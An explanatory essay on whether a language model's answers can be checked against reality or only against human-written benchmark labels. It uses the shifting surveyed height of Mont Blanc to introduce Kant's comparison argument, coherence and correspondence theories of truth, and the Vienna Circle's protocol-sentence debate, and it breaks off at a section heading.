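# Whether a language model's claims can be checked against reality or only against human labels

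## What a model's answer is compared with

To measure how often a large language model's answers are right, researchers usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions with stored answers. The model's score is the share of its replies that agree with the stored answers. People wrote those answers or copied them from something other people had written, so a high score is direct evidence that the model agrees with those people. It is evidence that the model is right about the world only to the extent that those people were right.

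People who build or read such tests have a practical reason to ask how far they can trust that second step. Philosophers ask more generally whether anyone can check a statement against the thing it is about or only against other statements.

If someone asked a model for the height of Mont Blanc in mid-October 2026, it would be hard to give a better answer than "4,807.47 metres". A party of 32 climbed to the summit on 17 September to measure it, according to ABC Color's *El Mont Blanc gana casi dos metros en tres años* (2026), and the chamber of surveyors of the French department of Haute-Savoie announced that figure on 14 October. Yet a benchmark could still mark the answer right or wrong, depending on which height it records as correct.

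### From the summit to the score

Surveyors measure Mont Blanc to the top of its cap of snow and ice, which by convention counts as the mountain's height. Wind, snowfall and temperature reshape the cap all year. The highest rock lies well below the top. Boursorama's *Le mont Blanc, "en perpétuel mouvement", mesuré à 4.807 mètres en 2026* (2026) reports that scientists put the rock at 4,792 metres in 2004 and that ground-penetrating radar gave 4,789.40 metres in 2026. The surveyors had not yet had time to explain the difference.

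The surveyors use satellite receivers on the summit and permanent GPS stations in the Chamonix valley, a method that fixes a position to the centimetre (20 Minutes, *Comment mesure-t-on la hauteur du Mont-Blanc ?*, 2023). Mathieu Peyréga of the mapping firm Sixense explains in the surveying journal Revue XYZ (2021) that the result must then be converted to an altitude. Satellite positioning gives a height above the ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical approximation of the Earth's shape, whereas the legal altitude in France is a height above a reference point near mean sea level at Marseille. The surveyors convert between the two with a grid from IGN, the national mapping institute. IGN revised the grid between the surveys of 2017 and 2021, and the revision alone would have added 2.9 centimetres to the summit's altitude even if the mountain had not moved.

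Early surveyors worked from the altitude of Lake Geneva, which they took to be 800 metres when it is closer to 350. Their calculations therefore started with an error of hundreds of metres, the surveyor Denis Borrel told 20 Minutes.

Next, someone has to publish the figure. The 2019 expedition measured 4,806.03 metres, but the surveyors withheld the result until 2021 because it was so low, according to Firstpost's *France lops metre off Mont Blanc's official height* (2021). For those two years, the latest published height was still the 2017 figure of 4,808.72 metres. Copying also introduces errors. An editor's note in Revue XYZ prints the record height of 2007 as 4,910.90 metres, which is a hundred metres too high. Sözcü's *Dünyaca ünlü dağın boyu yeniden değişti* (2026) puts the 2025 height at 4,808.76 metres and so gives a fall of 1.29 metres since then, while ABC Color gives a fall of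 29 centimetres. Sözcü probably got one digit wrong.

Eventually, someone writing a benchmark looks up the height and records it beside the question as the **reference answer**, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. A reference answer is one kind of **label**, a recorded human judgement about an item. Another kind is the word "offensive" that an annotator attaches to a sentence. Machine-learning researchers call the labels they score a model against the **ground truth**. The term can mislead, because they use it whether or not the labels are true.

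A **grader** is the person, program or second model that decides whether the model's output matches the reference answer. The grader has to do more than compare strings of characters, because different strings can express the same **claim**, which is the factual content of an output as distinct from its wording. For example, "4,807.47 m" and "4807,47 mètres" express the same claim, so a good grader accepts both. The **evaluator** designs the evaluation and draws conclusions from its scores, such as that one model is more accurate about geography than another.

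### An outdated answer and a faultless grader

The surveyors have measured the summit regularly since 2001. The table compares some of their results with the figure Henri and Joseph Vallot obtained by triangulation in the 1890s. The surveyors' values up to 2017 come from Outside's *Nouvelle mesure du mont Blanc* (2021), those for 2019 and 2021 from Firstpost, and the one for 2023 from RTBF's *France : le Mont Blanc a rétréci* (2023). The Vallots' figure and the latest value come from Lyon Capitale's *Le mont Blanc mesure officiellement 4807, 47 mètres* (2026). The values for 2024 and 2025 were calculated by subtraction, using the differences Lyon Capitale reports.

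| Survey | Height of the ice summit, in metres |
|---|---|
| 1892–94 (the Vallots) | 4,807.2 |
| 2001 | 4,810.40 |
| 2007 | 4,810.90 |
| September 2015 | 4,808.73 |
| 2017 | 4,808.72 |
| 2019 (unpublished until 2021) | 4,806.03 |
| 2021 | 4,807.81 |
| 2023 | 4,805.59 |
| 2024 | 4,807.51 |
| 2025 | 4,807.76 |
| 2026 | 4,807.47 |

Suppose a careful benchmark author recorded Mont Blanc's height in early 2020, using the latest official figure, 4,808.72 metres. In October 2026 an evaluator tests two models on this question. One has access to recent news and answers 4,807.47, which the grader marks wrong. The other has only older text and answers 4,808.72, which the grader marks right. The grader compared both answers with the reference correctly, but the evaluator still ranks the models in the wrong order. The reference was already outdated when the author recorded it, because the surveyors had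 a reading 2.69 metres lower on file.

*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used benchmarks of factual knowledge and found that a considerable portion of their questions had gone out of date. One remedy is to make the date part of the claim. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) scored eight models on questions about current facts, first on the answer alone and then on both the answer and its date. On the questions built from Wikipedia, performance fell by 21.7% on average when the date also had to be right. Some replies that would pass a check of the answer alone therefore give the wrong date.

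The precision of the reference answer matters as much as its date. Every height in the table rounds to 4,810 metres, so "about 4,810 metres" has been true at every survey, while a figure given to the centimetre can be out of date within weeks. A strict grader using 4,808.72 metres as the reference would reject the rounded answer, and one with a tolerance of five metres would accept nearly every height printed in schoolbooks. The evaluator decides how exact a claim to test by choosing the tolerance.

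An outdated label can also become accurate again. The Vallots' figure of 4,807.2 metres for Mont Blanc, which generations of French schoolchildren learned, was more than three and a half metres below the summit's height in 2007. It is within 27 centimetres of the 2026 height, and the Vallots' contemporaries put the precision of their work at about half a metre. A benchmark that had never updated the figure would now look well maintained, but only because the depth of snow on the summit had changed.

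### Three questions about one mark

People who argue about benchmarks often run together three questions that the example keeps apart.

The grader checks whether the output matches the label. This is easy for a single number and may be very hard for an essay, but in both cases the result depends only on the output, the label and the rule for comparing them. The grader doesn't need to examine the thing the output describes.

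Whether the label is true depends on the ice, so a better grader can't settle it. A label that is wrong about the facts is called a **label error**. An output that matches a false label earns a point for a false claim, while an output that doesn't match scores zero whether it is true or wildly false. For example, if the stored label is 4,808.72, replies of 4,807.47 and 9,000 both score zero, and the evaluator can't tell from the score whether either is true.

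An evaluator who doubts the stored height will most likely check it against another published figure, which is itself a label. Ten websites may agree because all ten copied one press release. In 2020, the published sources could all have given 4,808.72, and she could not have learned from them about the reading that the surveyors had withheld.

She could also have the summit measured again. Something similar happened in 2021, when Peyréga and his colleagues flew over Mont Blanc with a helicopter-borne laser scanner on 1 September and obtained 4,807.27 metres. The surveyors climbed up about two weeks later and obtained 4,807.81. Each method had an estimated error of about five centimetres, so a difference of 54 centimetres was far too large to be chance. Peyréga writes in Revue XYZ that his team had wrongly expected the two values to be very close. They checked their own data and found no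 fault, then recomputed the surveyors' result with different software and reproduced it to the centimetre. The best explanation was that both figures were correct when measured and the snow surface had risen in between. Since the surveyors had cleared away 30 to 40 centimetres of fresh snow before measuring, the total rise must have been 80 to 100 centimetres in a fortnight.

Opinions differ on whether the team was by then checking against the summit itself or had only added better labels.

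### What truth is and how one finds it out

Philosophers have competing definitions of the word "true", including when we apply it to the label. Under the **correspondence theory**, as Raatikainen describes it in *Truth and Theories of Truth*, a claim is true if it agrees with reality, or with the part of reality it is about. "Mont Blanc was 4,807.47 metres high on 17 September 2026" is true if the ice reached that height on that day, regardless of what anyone has written down.

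On the **coherence theory**, a claim is true if it fits into a larger system of claims, regardless of its relation to anything outside that system. The height would be true because it agrees with the other readings, the laws of optics, the weather records and so on. A weaker version takes no position on what truth is and holds only that this fit is what justifies believing a claim.

In their full-strength forms, these theories define what it is for a claim to be true. A **criterion of truth** is a procedure for finding out whether a claim is true. A definition can apply even where no criterion is available. The mountain's summit had some height at noon on 1 July 1700, before anyone is known to have climbed it, so on the correspondence theory a claim about that height is true or false, though no procedure can now establish which. Asking the surveyors' chamber, on the other hand, is a good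 criterion for the height in September 2026 but not a definition of it, since the mountain's height does not consist in what the chamber announces at Saint-Gervais. Raatikainen notes that for the pragmatists, who held that a concept amounts to its connections with human practice and experience, what truth is and how one tells it are not distinct questions.

The dispute over benchmarks is primarily about how to test whether a claim is true, rather than about what truth is. An evaluator can hold that truth is agreement with the facts and still doubt that any of her procedures ever reaches the facts. She can also usually test claims for coherence, by checking one source against another, without believing that truth is only coherence.

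### Two opposed answers

One answer is that the facts determine the result of some checks. The surveyors chose the receiver, the zero point at Marseille and the rule about fresh snow, but they could not then choose the height they measured. Peyréga's team expected its result to match the surveyors', but the two differed by half a metre, which no one had wanted. On this view, a reading of the height differs in kind from a human opinion about it, because the reading would have been different if the ice had been higher. The same applies to other outcome checks, which are tests whose result comes from an event or a computation, such as running a program, and not from an annotator's opinion of the claim.

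The opposing answer is that every check ends in a human representation. Even the most careful survey gives the evaluator a figure, which represents a height only given a conversion grid, a convention about snow, and someone's decision about which point counts as the top. Peyréga had to make that decision himself. About ten climbers were on the summit when he scanned it, with poles, ropes and ice axes. He filtered them out, disregarded a few isolated points above 4,807.3 metres, and wrote that choosing a single value involves some interpretation. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues more generally that data sets are constructed by arrangements of people and technologies and depend on the choices made along the way. It makes the modest recommendation that researchers state where and when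 their reference data are valid. Taken to its limit, though, the same idea leads to a much stronger conclusion, which goes back to Kant: if every attempt to check a judgement against its object produces another judgement, then nobody has ever compared a judgement with anything else.

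## Kant's argument that a judgement can be compared only with another judgement

The best-known version of this argument, which philosophers call the **comparison argument**, appeared in 1800 in a logic textbook published under Immanuel Kant's name. Vanzo's *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument* lists Gottlob Frege, John Dewey, Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson among the many who have advanced the argument since.

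Kant starts from the usual definition of truth as the agreement of a cognition with its object. He uses "cognition" for several kinds of mental representation, but here it means a judgement. Suppose a climber judges that Mont Blanc is 4,807 metres high and wants to find out whether her judgement agrees with the mountain. She can bring the mountain into the comparison only by looking at it, measuring it or reading about it, and then forming a judgement about what she finds. She can then see whether her two judgements agree. But because the mountain is outside her and both judgements are in her, Kant concludes that all anyone can ever assess is "whether my cognition of the object agrees with my cognition of the object".

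Kant compares this to a man who makes a statement in court and calls a witness to support it. Nobody there knows the witness, who tries to establish his own credibility by assuring the court that the man who called him is honest. The two men are only vouching for each other, so the court has no reason to believe either. Kant writes that the ancient sceptics accused the logicians of this mistake and that the accusation was fair. He adds that nobody can solve the problem.

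### The sceptics' circle

The ancients called such a circle a *diallelus*, from the Greek for "through one another". Kant probably took the courtroom example from the entry on the term in the French *Encyclopédie*, which Vanzo considers his most likely source.

The idea is much older. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus describes a form of circular reasoning in which the proof of a claim needs confirmation from the claim itself. He lists it as one of five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead people to suspend judgement, and it is most effective in combination with the others. Suppose, to use his example, that a tower looks round from a distance and square from close up. If someone appeals to a further observation to settle the shape, a sceptic can ask what confirms that observation, and can keep asking this forever. If she appeals instead to a theory of how distance distorts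 what we see, and then defends the theory by citing observations, she has argued in a circle. If she simply assumes that close views are accurate, the sceptic can just as fairly assume the opposite. The other two modes are that people disagree without end and that a thing's appearance depends on who perceives it.

Kant's argument requires only the weaker claim that whatever confirms a judgement is another judgement, which needs confirmation just as much.

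### Whether the passage is Kant's

Kant never published a self-contained account of formal logic, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*. At Kant's request, the philosopher Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled the textbook now known as the *Jäsche Logic* from notes Kant had written in his copy of another author's logic book and used for his lectures. But Lu-Adler (2015), in *Constructing a Demonstration of Logical Rules*, points out that Jäsche also drew on other material, including students' lecture transcripts, without telling readers what he had used. The scholar Terry Boswell, whom Lu-Adler quotes, thinks Jäsche may have added phrases or even whole sentences of his own to join the pieces together.

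Boswell still considers the book indispensable and objects only to relying on it alone. Scholars therefore test its passages one at a time. For instance, Sommerlatte (2018), in *Erkenntnis in Kant's Logical Works*, compared the book's account of cognition with Kant's notes and his students' lecture notes.

The passage on truth does well in such a test, because Vanzo found the argument, in the same terms, in a transcript of lectures that Kant gave just after finishing the *Critique of Pure Reason*, published in 1781. Transcripts from the 1770s contain it too. Jäsche may have chosen some of the words, but he can't have invented an argument that students were writing down about two decades before his book appeared.

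### The argument in five steps

Vanzo reconstructs the argument as follows, using "cognition" and "judgement" interchangeably:

1. Truth is the agreement of a judgement with its object.
2. To establish whether a judgement agrees with its object, one has to compare the two.
3. Nobody can compare a judgement with its object.
4. So nobody can establish which judgements agree with their objects.
5. So nobody can establish which judgements are true.

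The argument's first premise is the correspondence theory of truth. Kant calls it a "mere nominal definition", meaning a correct definition that doesn't let anyone tell whether a given item fits it.

Kant never states the premise that we can find out whether a judgement agrees with its object only by comparing the two. Vanzo supplies it because the argument has a gap without it. If there were some other way to find out, it would matter very little that we can't compare them.

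The argument depends mostly on the premise that nobody can compare a judgement with its object, and Kant gives surprisingly weak reasons for it. He says that the object is outside me and the cognition is in me, but he doesn't explain why that should prevent a comparison. He also says that I can compare the object with my cognition only by cognising the object. Vanzo replies that this hardly looks like a difficulty, since nobody could compare a judgement with an object completely unknown to them.

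Vanzo finds a better reason in the courtroom example, though it has to be filled out from Kant's other works. The argument applies only to judgements that depend on the senses. Anyone can prove that all humans are animals by analysing the word "human", without examining any humans. Kant also thought he could prove some general claims about the world without observation, such as that every change has a cause. But a judgement that a chair is red needs support from what someone has seen.

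For Kant, though, sensation alone doesn't present any particular object. Someone who sees a red chair is already applying the concepts of a chair and of redness, and so is making a judgement. Such judgements can be wrong, because people also make them in dreams and when their senses deceive them. Someone who checks a judgement *p* against what she sees is therefore checking it against further judgements *q*, *r* and *s*, which she has no stronger reason to believe than *p*.

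### Wolff's coherent and mistaken system

One answer is the weaker version of the coherence theory, on which *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* might support one another by fitting together, even if none of them has any support of its own. Similarly, a court can learn something from witnesses it doesn't know, if there are enough of them and they agree.

Kant rejected it for judgements about the world, and his example was Christian Wolff, the leading German philosopher of the generation before him. Kant regarded Wolff's philosophy as a model of systematic order but thought it contained false principles, wrong definitions and fallacious proofs.

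One could object that a system with fallacious proofs isn't really coherent. Vanzo replies that Kant's main complaint was that Wolff had tried to prove claims about matters on which no possible experience has any bearing, not that the proofs were bad. Even if every proof had been flawless and the claims had all fitted together, a reader would still have had no reason to believe them.

A short calculation supports Kant here. Suppose that each witness confirms a statement with probability *a* if it is true and with probability *b* if it is false. Then *n* independent confirmations multiply the odds that it is true by (*a*/*b*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, ten witnesses turn even odds into odds of about 58 to 1, although each witness alone is only slightly better than a coin toss. If witnesses are as likely to confirm a false statement as a true one, *a* equals *b*, the factor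 is 1, and no number of witnesses changes the odds. If nine of the ten witnesses in the first example only repeat what the tenth told them, the odds rise to just 1.5 to 1, the same as with one witness.

So agreement can only strengthen evidence that already exists. Wolff's theorems are like the witnesses who repeat what they heard, because he derived them from his definitions. Their fit with one another was no extra evidence that the definitions described anything. An evaluator who finds the same height for Mont Blanc on ten websites has to find out where each site got it before she can say how strongly their agreement supports that figure.

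### Three ways to respond

Philosophers who find the argument compelling have drawn at least three different conclusions from it.

A sceptic accepts all five steps. Vanzo gives Sextus Empiricus as the example, but Sextus was more cautious. Sextus begins his book by distinguishing sceptics, who go on searching, from philosophers who assert that nobody can grasp the truth, so a sceptic of his kind would not assert the conclusion of Kant's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), modern scepticism questions whether knowledge is possible, whereas scepticism of his school questions whether it is rational to believe. In daily life Sextus followed appearances. He granted that honey tastes sweet but suspended judgement on whether it is sweet in its essence. He could have planned a climb from a map of Mont Blanc without believing that the map was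 true.

Putnam thought the conclusion did follow but that nobody could accept it, so he rejected the definition of truth as correspondence. David (2016), in *Anti-Realism*, thinks this sort of reasoning has done more than anything else to draw people away from realism, the view that much of the world exists independently of minds and that thoughts are true when they correspond to it. He divides the reasoning into two stages. The first is an argument for the sceptical result that, if realism is right, nobody could know anything about the world. The second combines that result with the premise that knowledge of the world is possible, from which it follows that realism is wrong. The passage in the *Jäsche Logic* contains only the first stage, so a reader could take it as an argument for scepticism without going on to reject realism.

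George Berkeley, writing in the early eighteenth century, concluded that physical things depend on minds. On his view, there is a gap between a judgement and its object only if the object exists outside every mind. If the object is in some sense the mind's own product, we have direct access to it and can tell which judgements about it are true.

Scholars disagree about which conclusion Kant drew. Many have taken him to be arguing against the correspondence definition, as Putnam later did. Vanzo thinks this is a mistake, because Kant still relies on the definition later in the same section of the *Logic*, and at least eleven sentences in his writings and lectures from 1781 onwards define truth as the agreement of a cognition with its object. On Vanzo's reading, Kant responded much as Berkeley had. David is less sure that such a short summary represents Kant fairly.

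Still, the position is consistent, as David's own analysis helps show. Realists usually hold both that the world is independent of minds and that truth is correspondence, but neither view entails the other. Someone can say that a judgement is true if it corresponds to a fact and also that all facts depend on minds. So Kant could deny that physical objects are independent of minds and still keep the ordinary definition of truth.

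### Kant's way out

Kant distinguishes two senses of "outside me". A thing can be outside me by being somewhere else in space, as Mont Blanc is for a reader in Paris, or by existing independently of my mind, as what Kant calls a "thing in itself". Kant thinks the comparison argument works only if mountains and chairs are outside us in the second sense. Vanzo therefore replaces the premise that nobody can compare a judgement with its object with two others. The first is that such a comparison is impossible if objects are things in themselves, and the second is that they are things in themselves. Kant accepts the first and denies the second, at least for objects in space and time.

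Having denied it, he still needs a way to sort true judgements from dreams and illusions. Vanzo gathers one from several of his works and calls it Kant's criterion of empirical truth. We are justified in accepting a judgement as true if it meets three conditions:

- It rests on the senses. A sign of this is that we can't help making it when we look.
- It does not imply the existence of anything that experience could never contain, such as an object outside time or without any size.
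- It describes an event that we can infer, by way of cause and effect, from events described in other judgements that meet the first two conditions.

Suppose a climber on Mont Blanc sees fresh snow on the path and so can't help judging that it has fallen there. The snow takes up space and lasts for a while, as any object of experience must, and a storm that people in Chamonix watched over the summit the night before explains why it is there. If she had dreamt the snow, it might have looked exactly the same, but no storm would have caused it and it wouldn't have wet her boots. Kant says that truth differs from dream in how representations connect with one another according to rules, not in the quality of the representations.

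Judgements that pass this test can then support others, by induction or deduction, because we have reason to trust them. The two teams that measured Mont Blanc in 2021 reasoned in a similar way. They could accept both heights once they saw that the build-up of snow between the two dates would have produced the difference.

As Vanzo acknowledges, the condition about causes makes this partly a test of coherence. The condition about the senses makes it more than that, and Wolff's metaphysics fails this second condition. Whether to call the procedure "comparing a judgement with its object" depends largely on what one means by "comparing". Vanzo calls it that because he means checking a judgement against reliable information about the object. Someone who uses the word more strictly can say that Kant found a way to establish truth without comparing.

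Kant's criterion covers only claims about what we can experience. He thought that nobody could give a test for every kind of claim. Such a test would have to ignore the differences between objects in order to cover all of them, but it would also have to take those differences into account, because a true judgement has to agree with the particular object it is about.

### What it costs

The criterion works only if the objects we perceive obey the laws it relies on. Kant thinks they must, because our minds give experience its form in space, time and causal order, and nothing could appear to us without obeying those laws. But this argument applies only to objects as they appear to us. He argues that the senses reveal how things relate to us, and that we cannot infer from those relations what the things are like in themselves.

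Kant holds that things in themselves are not in space. Height is a spatial property, so on his view Mont Blanc has no height in itself. The surveyors' figure is true of the mountain as it appears to creatures with senses and minds like ours.

An evaluator could probably accept that. The model's answer, the label and the survey all concern the mountain that people climb, and Kant's criterion applies to that mountain. But if she accepts his solution, she can't claim that her check shows how things are apart from human experience. Anyone who raised the comparison problem to find that out will feel that Kant has answered a different question.

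The guarantee is also less secure than Kant believed. One of the laws Vanzo lists is that every object of experience is extended in Euclidean space. Since general relativity, physicists have thought that space around massive bodies is not exactly Euclidean, and engineers must allow for relativity in the satellite positioning the Mont Blanc surveyors use. Most scientists would probably keep the criterion and treat its laws as well-tested assumptions that may need revision. But then the criterion is no longer certain in advance, and a sceptic can ask what supports the assumptions.

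### Whether knowing requires comparing

Kant tried to show that comparison is possible after all. David asks why anyone should need it, leaving to one side, for most of his paper, the dispute over whether it can be done. He breaks the claim that realists must compare their thoughts with the world into a chain of smaller steps:

1. Someone knows a thing only if she knows that her belief about it is true.
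2. If truth is correspondence with reality, she knows that her belief is true only if she knows that it corresponds with reality.
3. She knows that it corresponds with reality only if she has compared the belief with reality.

Together these steps imply that, if truth is correspondence, nobody knows anything without first comparing a belief with reality. David thinks every step is wrong.

He argues against the first step with the example of a grey shirt. To know that his shirt is grey, he must believe that it is grey, and the belief must be true. He does not also have to know that the belief is true. That would be a second piece of knowledge, about his own mind, and most people who look at a shirt form no opinion about their beliefs. Small children and some animals know things about their surroundings although they lack the concept of a true belief. The step seems plausible because nobody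 can know a falsehood, but it turns that uncontroversial principle into a demand for knowledge about knowledge.

The second step fails in the case of water. Water is H<sub>2</sub>O, but our ancestors knew that they were drinking water long before anyone knew that they were drinking H<sub>2</sub>O. Similarly, even if truth is correspondence with reality, someone may know that a belief is true without having heard of correspondence. David adds that people usually recognise water by its look and taste, without a chemical analysis. A definition of truth likewise doesn't have to supply a way of finding out what is true.

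He admits that the analogy is imperfect. Chemical analysis is at least one good way to identify water, whereas the correspondence theory does not seem to provide any way to identify truths.

David objects to the third step by describing how someone could learn that her belief corresponds with reality without comparing anything. She looks at the shirt and learns that it is grey. Later she notices that she believes it is grey, and concludes that this belief is true. If she also accepts the correspondence theory, she can conclude that the belief corresponds with reality.

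David is answering opponents who claim that realism makes knowledge impossible because it requires a comparison, so he only has to show that realism doesn't require one. A sceptic will object that his answer assumes the point in question, that she learned the colour of the shirt by looking. It does, and it would be worthless as a reply to scepticism, but David isn't trying to prove that anyone knows anything. Any good reason to doubt that people can see the colour of a shirt would have to come from something other than the definition of truth.

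His objection about the grey shirt does not apply to Vanzo's version of the argument. The five steps concern what it takes to *establish* whether a judgement is true, and someone who wants to establish this is already thinking about the judgement and its truth. The objection about reaching correspondence by inference does apply, because it describes a way to establish agreement without a comparison.

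David allows that people do sometimes compare, when they test a belief they already have. He objects that the argument treats all knowledge as if it came from such tests, while perception and inference mostly give us new beliefs without testing old ones. An evaluator's work is the exceptional case, because she starts with a claim the model has made and asks whether it is true. She needs to know the mountain's height, but she doesn't need to compare the claim with the mountain. Once she knows the height, she can work out whether the model is right, just as someone who knows the shirt is grey can work out that the belief "it's grey" is true.

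### Whether truth is any use as a goal

Pragmatists have a reply that does not depend on any of David's three steps. Even if truth is correspondence and a definition needn't come with a test, they argue, there would be no point in aiming for correspondence if we could never find out whether we had achieved it. Kaspers (2022), in *Alethic pluralism for pragmatists*, calls this the comparison objection. He takes the name from the philosopher Douglas McDermid, who found some form of the objection in virtually every major pragmatist.

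Richard Rorty made the argument most bluntly when he wrote that if he doubts one of his beliefs, he can only ask whether it is adequately justified. Asking whether it is true does not change what he does next, and pragmatists think a distinction that makes no difference to practice should make none to philosophy. Rorty also imagined gods who are amused to see our predictions improve while our picture of the world gets less accurate, though we usually take successful predictions as a sign of accuracy.

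Huw Price replied with a thought experiment about a community whose members care only about justification. If two of them hold contradictory opinions, and each is justified by his own evidence, neither has any reason to mind the disagreement. If they both aimed at truth, they would know that at least one of them had failed, and each would have a motive to find out why the other disagrees. So aiming at truth changes what people do, even if nobody can be certain of having reached it.

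Kaspers extends the reply from truth in general to correspondence in particular. He imagines two scientists whose theories serve every practical purpose equally well but contradict each other about what exists. A traditional pragmatist has to say that neither scientist has made a mistake. Kaspers worries that, in ordinary research, this view lets an overconfident scientist ignore rival theories. If she thinks her own theory is probably adequate for every purpose, she can infer that a rival is probably either worse or just as good, and ignore it in both cases. A scientist who believes in correspondence can't reason like this, because she thinks that at least one of two contradictory theories is false, and it could be hers. Kaspers concludes that pragmatists should accept correspondence in fields such as science, where stubbornness does harm, but not in matters of taste. He still treats the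 pragmatist notion of truth as more fundamental.

These replies show that aiming at truth is useful. That is what a pragmatist asks for, although usefulness alone wouldn't persuade anyone else that truth is correspondence. The history of Mont Blanc supports the replies. In 2020, a careful person was fully justified in giving the mountain's latest published height, although the surveyors were withholding a lower one. Rorty could say that people simply acquired a better justification in 2021. But someone who wanted the actual height, and not just a justified belief about it, had a reason to ask whether there was a newer reading.

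The objection also depends heavily on the claim that we can never recognise the truth. If we often fail to recognise it, we have a reason to check more carefully, but the goal is useless only if we can never succeed. The main reason to believe that we can never succeed is the comparison argument, so pragmatists who use the objection against David are relying on a conclusion he has already disputed.

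### Relying on a label without checking it

Few evaluators verify the labels they use. If knowing something required comparing a judgement with its object, an evaluator who copied the height of Mont Blanc from the surveyors' announcement wouldn't know the height and couldn't say whether the model had got it right. David, however, accepts that people acquire knowledge from informants they know to be reliable. If the surveyors are reliable and their figure is correct, she can know the height without measuring it herself and use that knowledge to mark the model's answer.

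Both conditions matter. Someone who happens to get the right figure from a careless website has a true label but doesn't know the height. Someone who took the current height from the surveyors in 2020 had an excellent source but a false label, so she didn't know the height either, and she couldn't have discovered this from her desk. David's argument shows that someone can know the height without checking it, but it doesn't give her a way to tell from the label alone whether she does.

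She can do better with a large set of labels than with a single one, because she can test their source by checking a sample of them. Suppose she draws 200 labels at random, has someone verify each carefully, and finds no errors. If 1.5% of all the labels were wrong, she would have had only about a 5% chance of finding no errors in the sample. So she has good reason to rely on the thousands she hasn't checked, although she still can't say which of them are wrong.

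This works only if whoever verifies the sample has access to something other than the labels and whatever they were copied from. If she trusted the labels because several strong models agreed with them, and trusted the models because they had scored well on those labels, her reasoning would be circular in the way the sceptics described, and a larger sample would not fix it.

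## Whether a statement can be compared with a fact

In the 1930s, the philosopher Moritz Schlick argued that people can compare a statement with a fact. His example was a traveller who reads in a guidebook that a cathedral has two spires, then stands in front of the cathedral and counts them. Lewis (1991), in *Hidden Agendas*, reports that Schlick's colleagues found a "detestable metaphysics" in this example.

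The colleagues were members or allies of the Vienna Circle, a discussion group for philosophers, mathematicians and social scientists that Schlick had founded in 1924. They wanted to rid philosophy of "metaphysics", by which they meant claims that no observation could support or undermine. Two of them, the economist and sociologist Otto Neurath and the philosopher Carl Hempel, held that we can compare a statement only with other statements. On their view, Schlick looked at the cathedral, formed the statement "I count two spires", and compared that statement with the guidebook's. Hempel discussed the question in two 1935 papers, both reprinted in his *Selected Philosophical Essays*.

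Their position restates, for sentences, Kant's premise that nobody can compare a judgement with its object. It matters less if David is right that knowledge doesn't require such a comparison. But an evaluator wants to test a claim she already has, and she would have reason to worry if looking at the world could only give her another sentence.

### Protocol sentences

The dispute began over the records that scientists keep. A **protocol sentence** reports an observation, as an entry in a laboratory notebook does. Rudolf Carnap, another leading member of the Circle, had proposed that such sentences need no verification, so scientists can test everything else against them.

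Neurath (1932) replied in *Protocol Sentences* that these records of observation can be as wrong as any other sentence. In his example, a complete protocol records that Otto noted at 3:17 that he had said to himself at 3:16 that he had perceived a table in the room at 3:15. The wording is deliberately clumsy because something can go wrong at each stage. Otto may have hallucinated the table, or he may have seen only a bird and written "table" to amuse himself. Both would still be possible with a shorter entry such as "table here now", but they would be harder to notice.

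Neurath then imagined a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that he perceived only a table in the room, and with his right that, at the same moment, he perceived only a bird there. Scientists can't accept both protocols, and they may have no way to tell which one to reject. Since they sometimes have to reject a protocol because it contradicts another, Neurath saw no reason why they shouldn't also reject one that contradicts a large body of laws and other observations. They could also keep the new protocol and change the rest of the system to fit it.

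He compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never bring it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it.

Neurath gave no special standing even to a person's own protocol sentences. When Robinson Crusoe reads what he wrote yesterday, he is in the same position as his companion Friday, who can read the same page. Neurath pictured a sorting machine that people feed with protocol sentences. The accepted laws and observations work its gears, and a bell rings whenever a new sentence contradicts them. Someone must then replace the sentence or rebuild the machine, no matter whose sentence it was.

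This accurately describes much of what careful people do. For example, anyone who knows the other readings for Mont Blanc will reject the misprinted height of 4,910.90 metres without measuring the mountain again.

### Any number of consistent stories

Schlick agreed that written protocols can be wrong. But he objected that if scientists could revise every sentence and test it only against other sentences, truth would be nothing more than agreement among statements, as the coherence theory holds.

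Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, argued that anyone who judges truth only by whether statements fit together has to believe fairy tales. A writer with enough imagination can describe a grotesque world without contradicting himself. He can avoid a clash with astronomy and history by setting the story on a distant star that nobody can observe, though strictly speaking he doesn't need to. If his story clashes with a chemistry textbook, he can demand that the chemists change their book. They can't answer that they have observed the chemicals, because on this theory only the fit between statements counts.

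He also pointed out that there is more than one way to remove a contradiction. For example, any two of these statements are consistent, but all three together are not: the guidebook is right about the cathedral's spires, the guidebook gives their number as two, and the cathedral has one spire. Giving up any one of them restores consistency, so three different systems are possible. Ten unrelated conflicts like this would leave 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, consistent systems, even if we gave up only one statement per conflict. We can't tell from coherence which of them describes the world.

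Neurath's side could add a rule of economy, on which scientists keep whichever statements require the least change to the rest. Schlick thought that before applying this rule, we would have to exclude jokes and lies by asking where each statement came from. Once we know that, we usually know how far to trust the statement, so we have little need for the rule. We do accept facts of geography that many people report, for example, but only because we know how people arrive at such reports and trust the method.

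One objection to the coherence theory, which goes back to Bertrand Russell in 1907, is that a false statement can fit some set of statements just as well as a true statement fits another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* (1996) illustrates this with the statements that Jane Austen was hanged for murder and that she died in bed. Coherence theorists answer that a true statement must fit a set that people actually believe, or would believe at the end of inquiry, and nobody believes the story in which Austen was hanged.

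The philosopher Ralph Walker asked what makes it true that people believe one set of beliefs and not another. If this is true because it fits a set of beliefs, the same question arises about that set. If it is true simply because people do believe the set, then at least one statement is true because of a fact. Coherence theorists reply that they never denied that people have beliefs, and that "people believe this set" is still true only because it fits the set. This reply probably lets them avoid contradicting themselves.

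But their reply doesn't help an evaluator much, because the label she doubts is usually one that people believe, and she wants to know whether they are right. Schlick's advice to ask where a statement came from is more useful. She might find that ten sources copied one press release, or that surveyors measured the mountain.

### Schlick's affirmations

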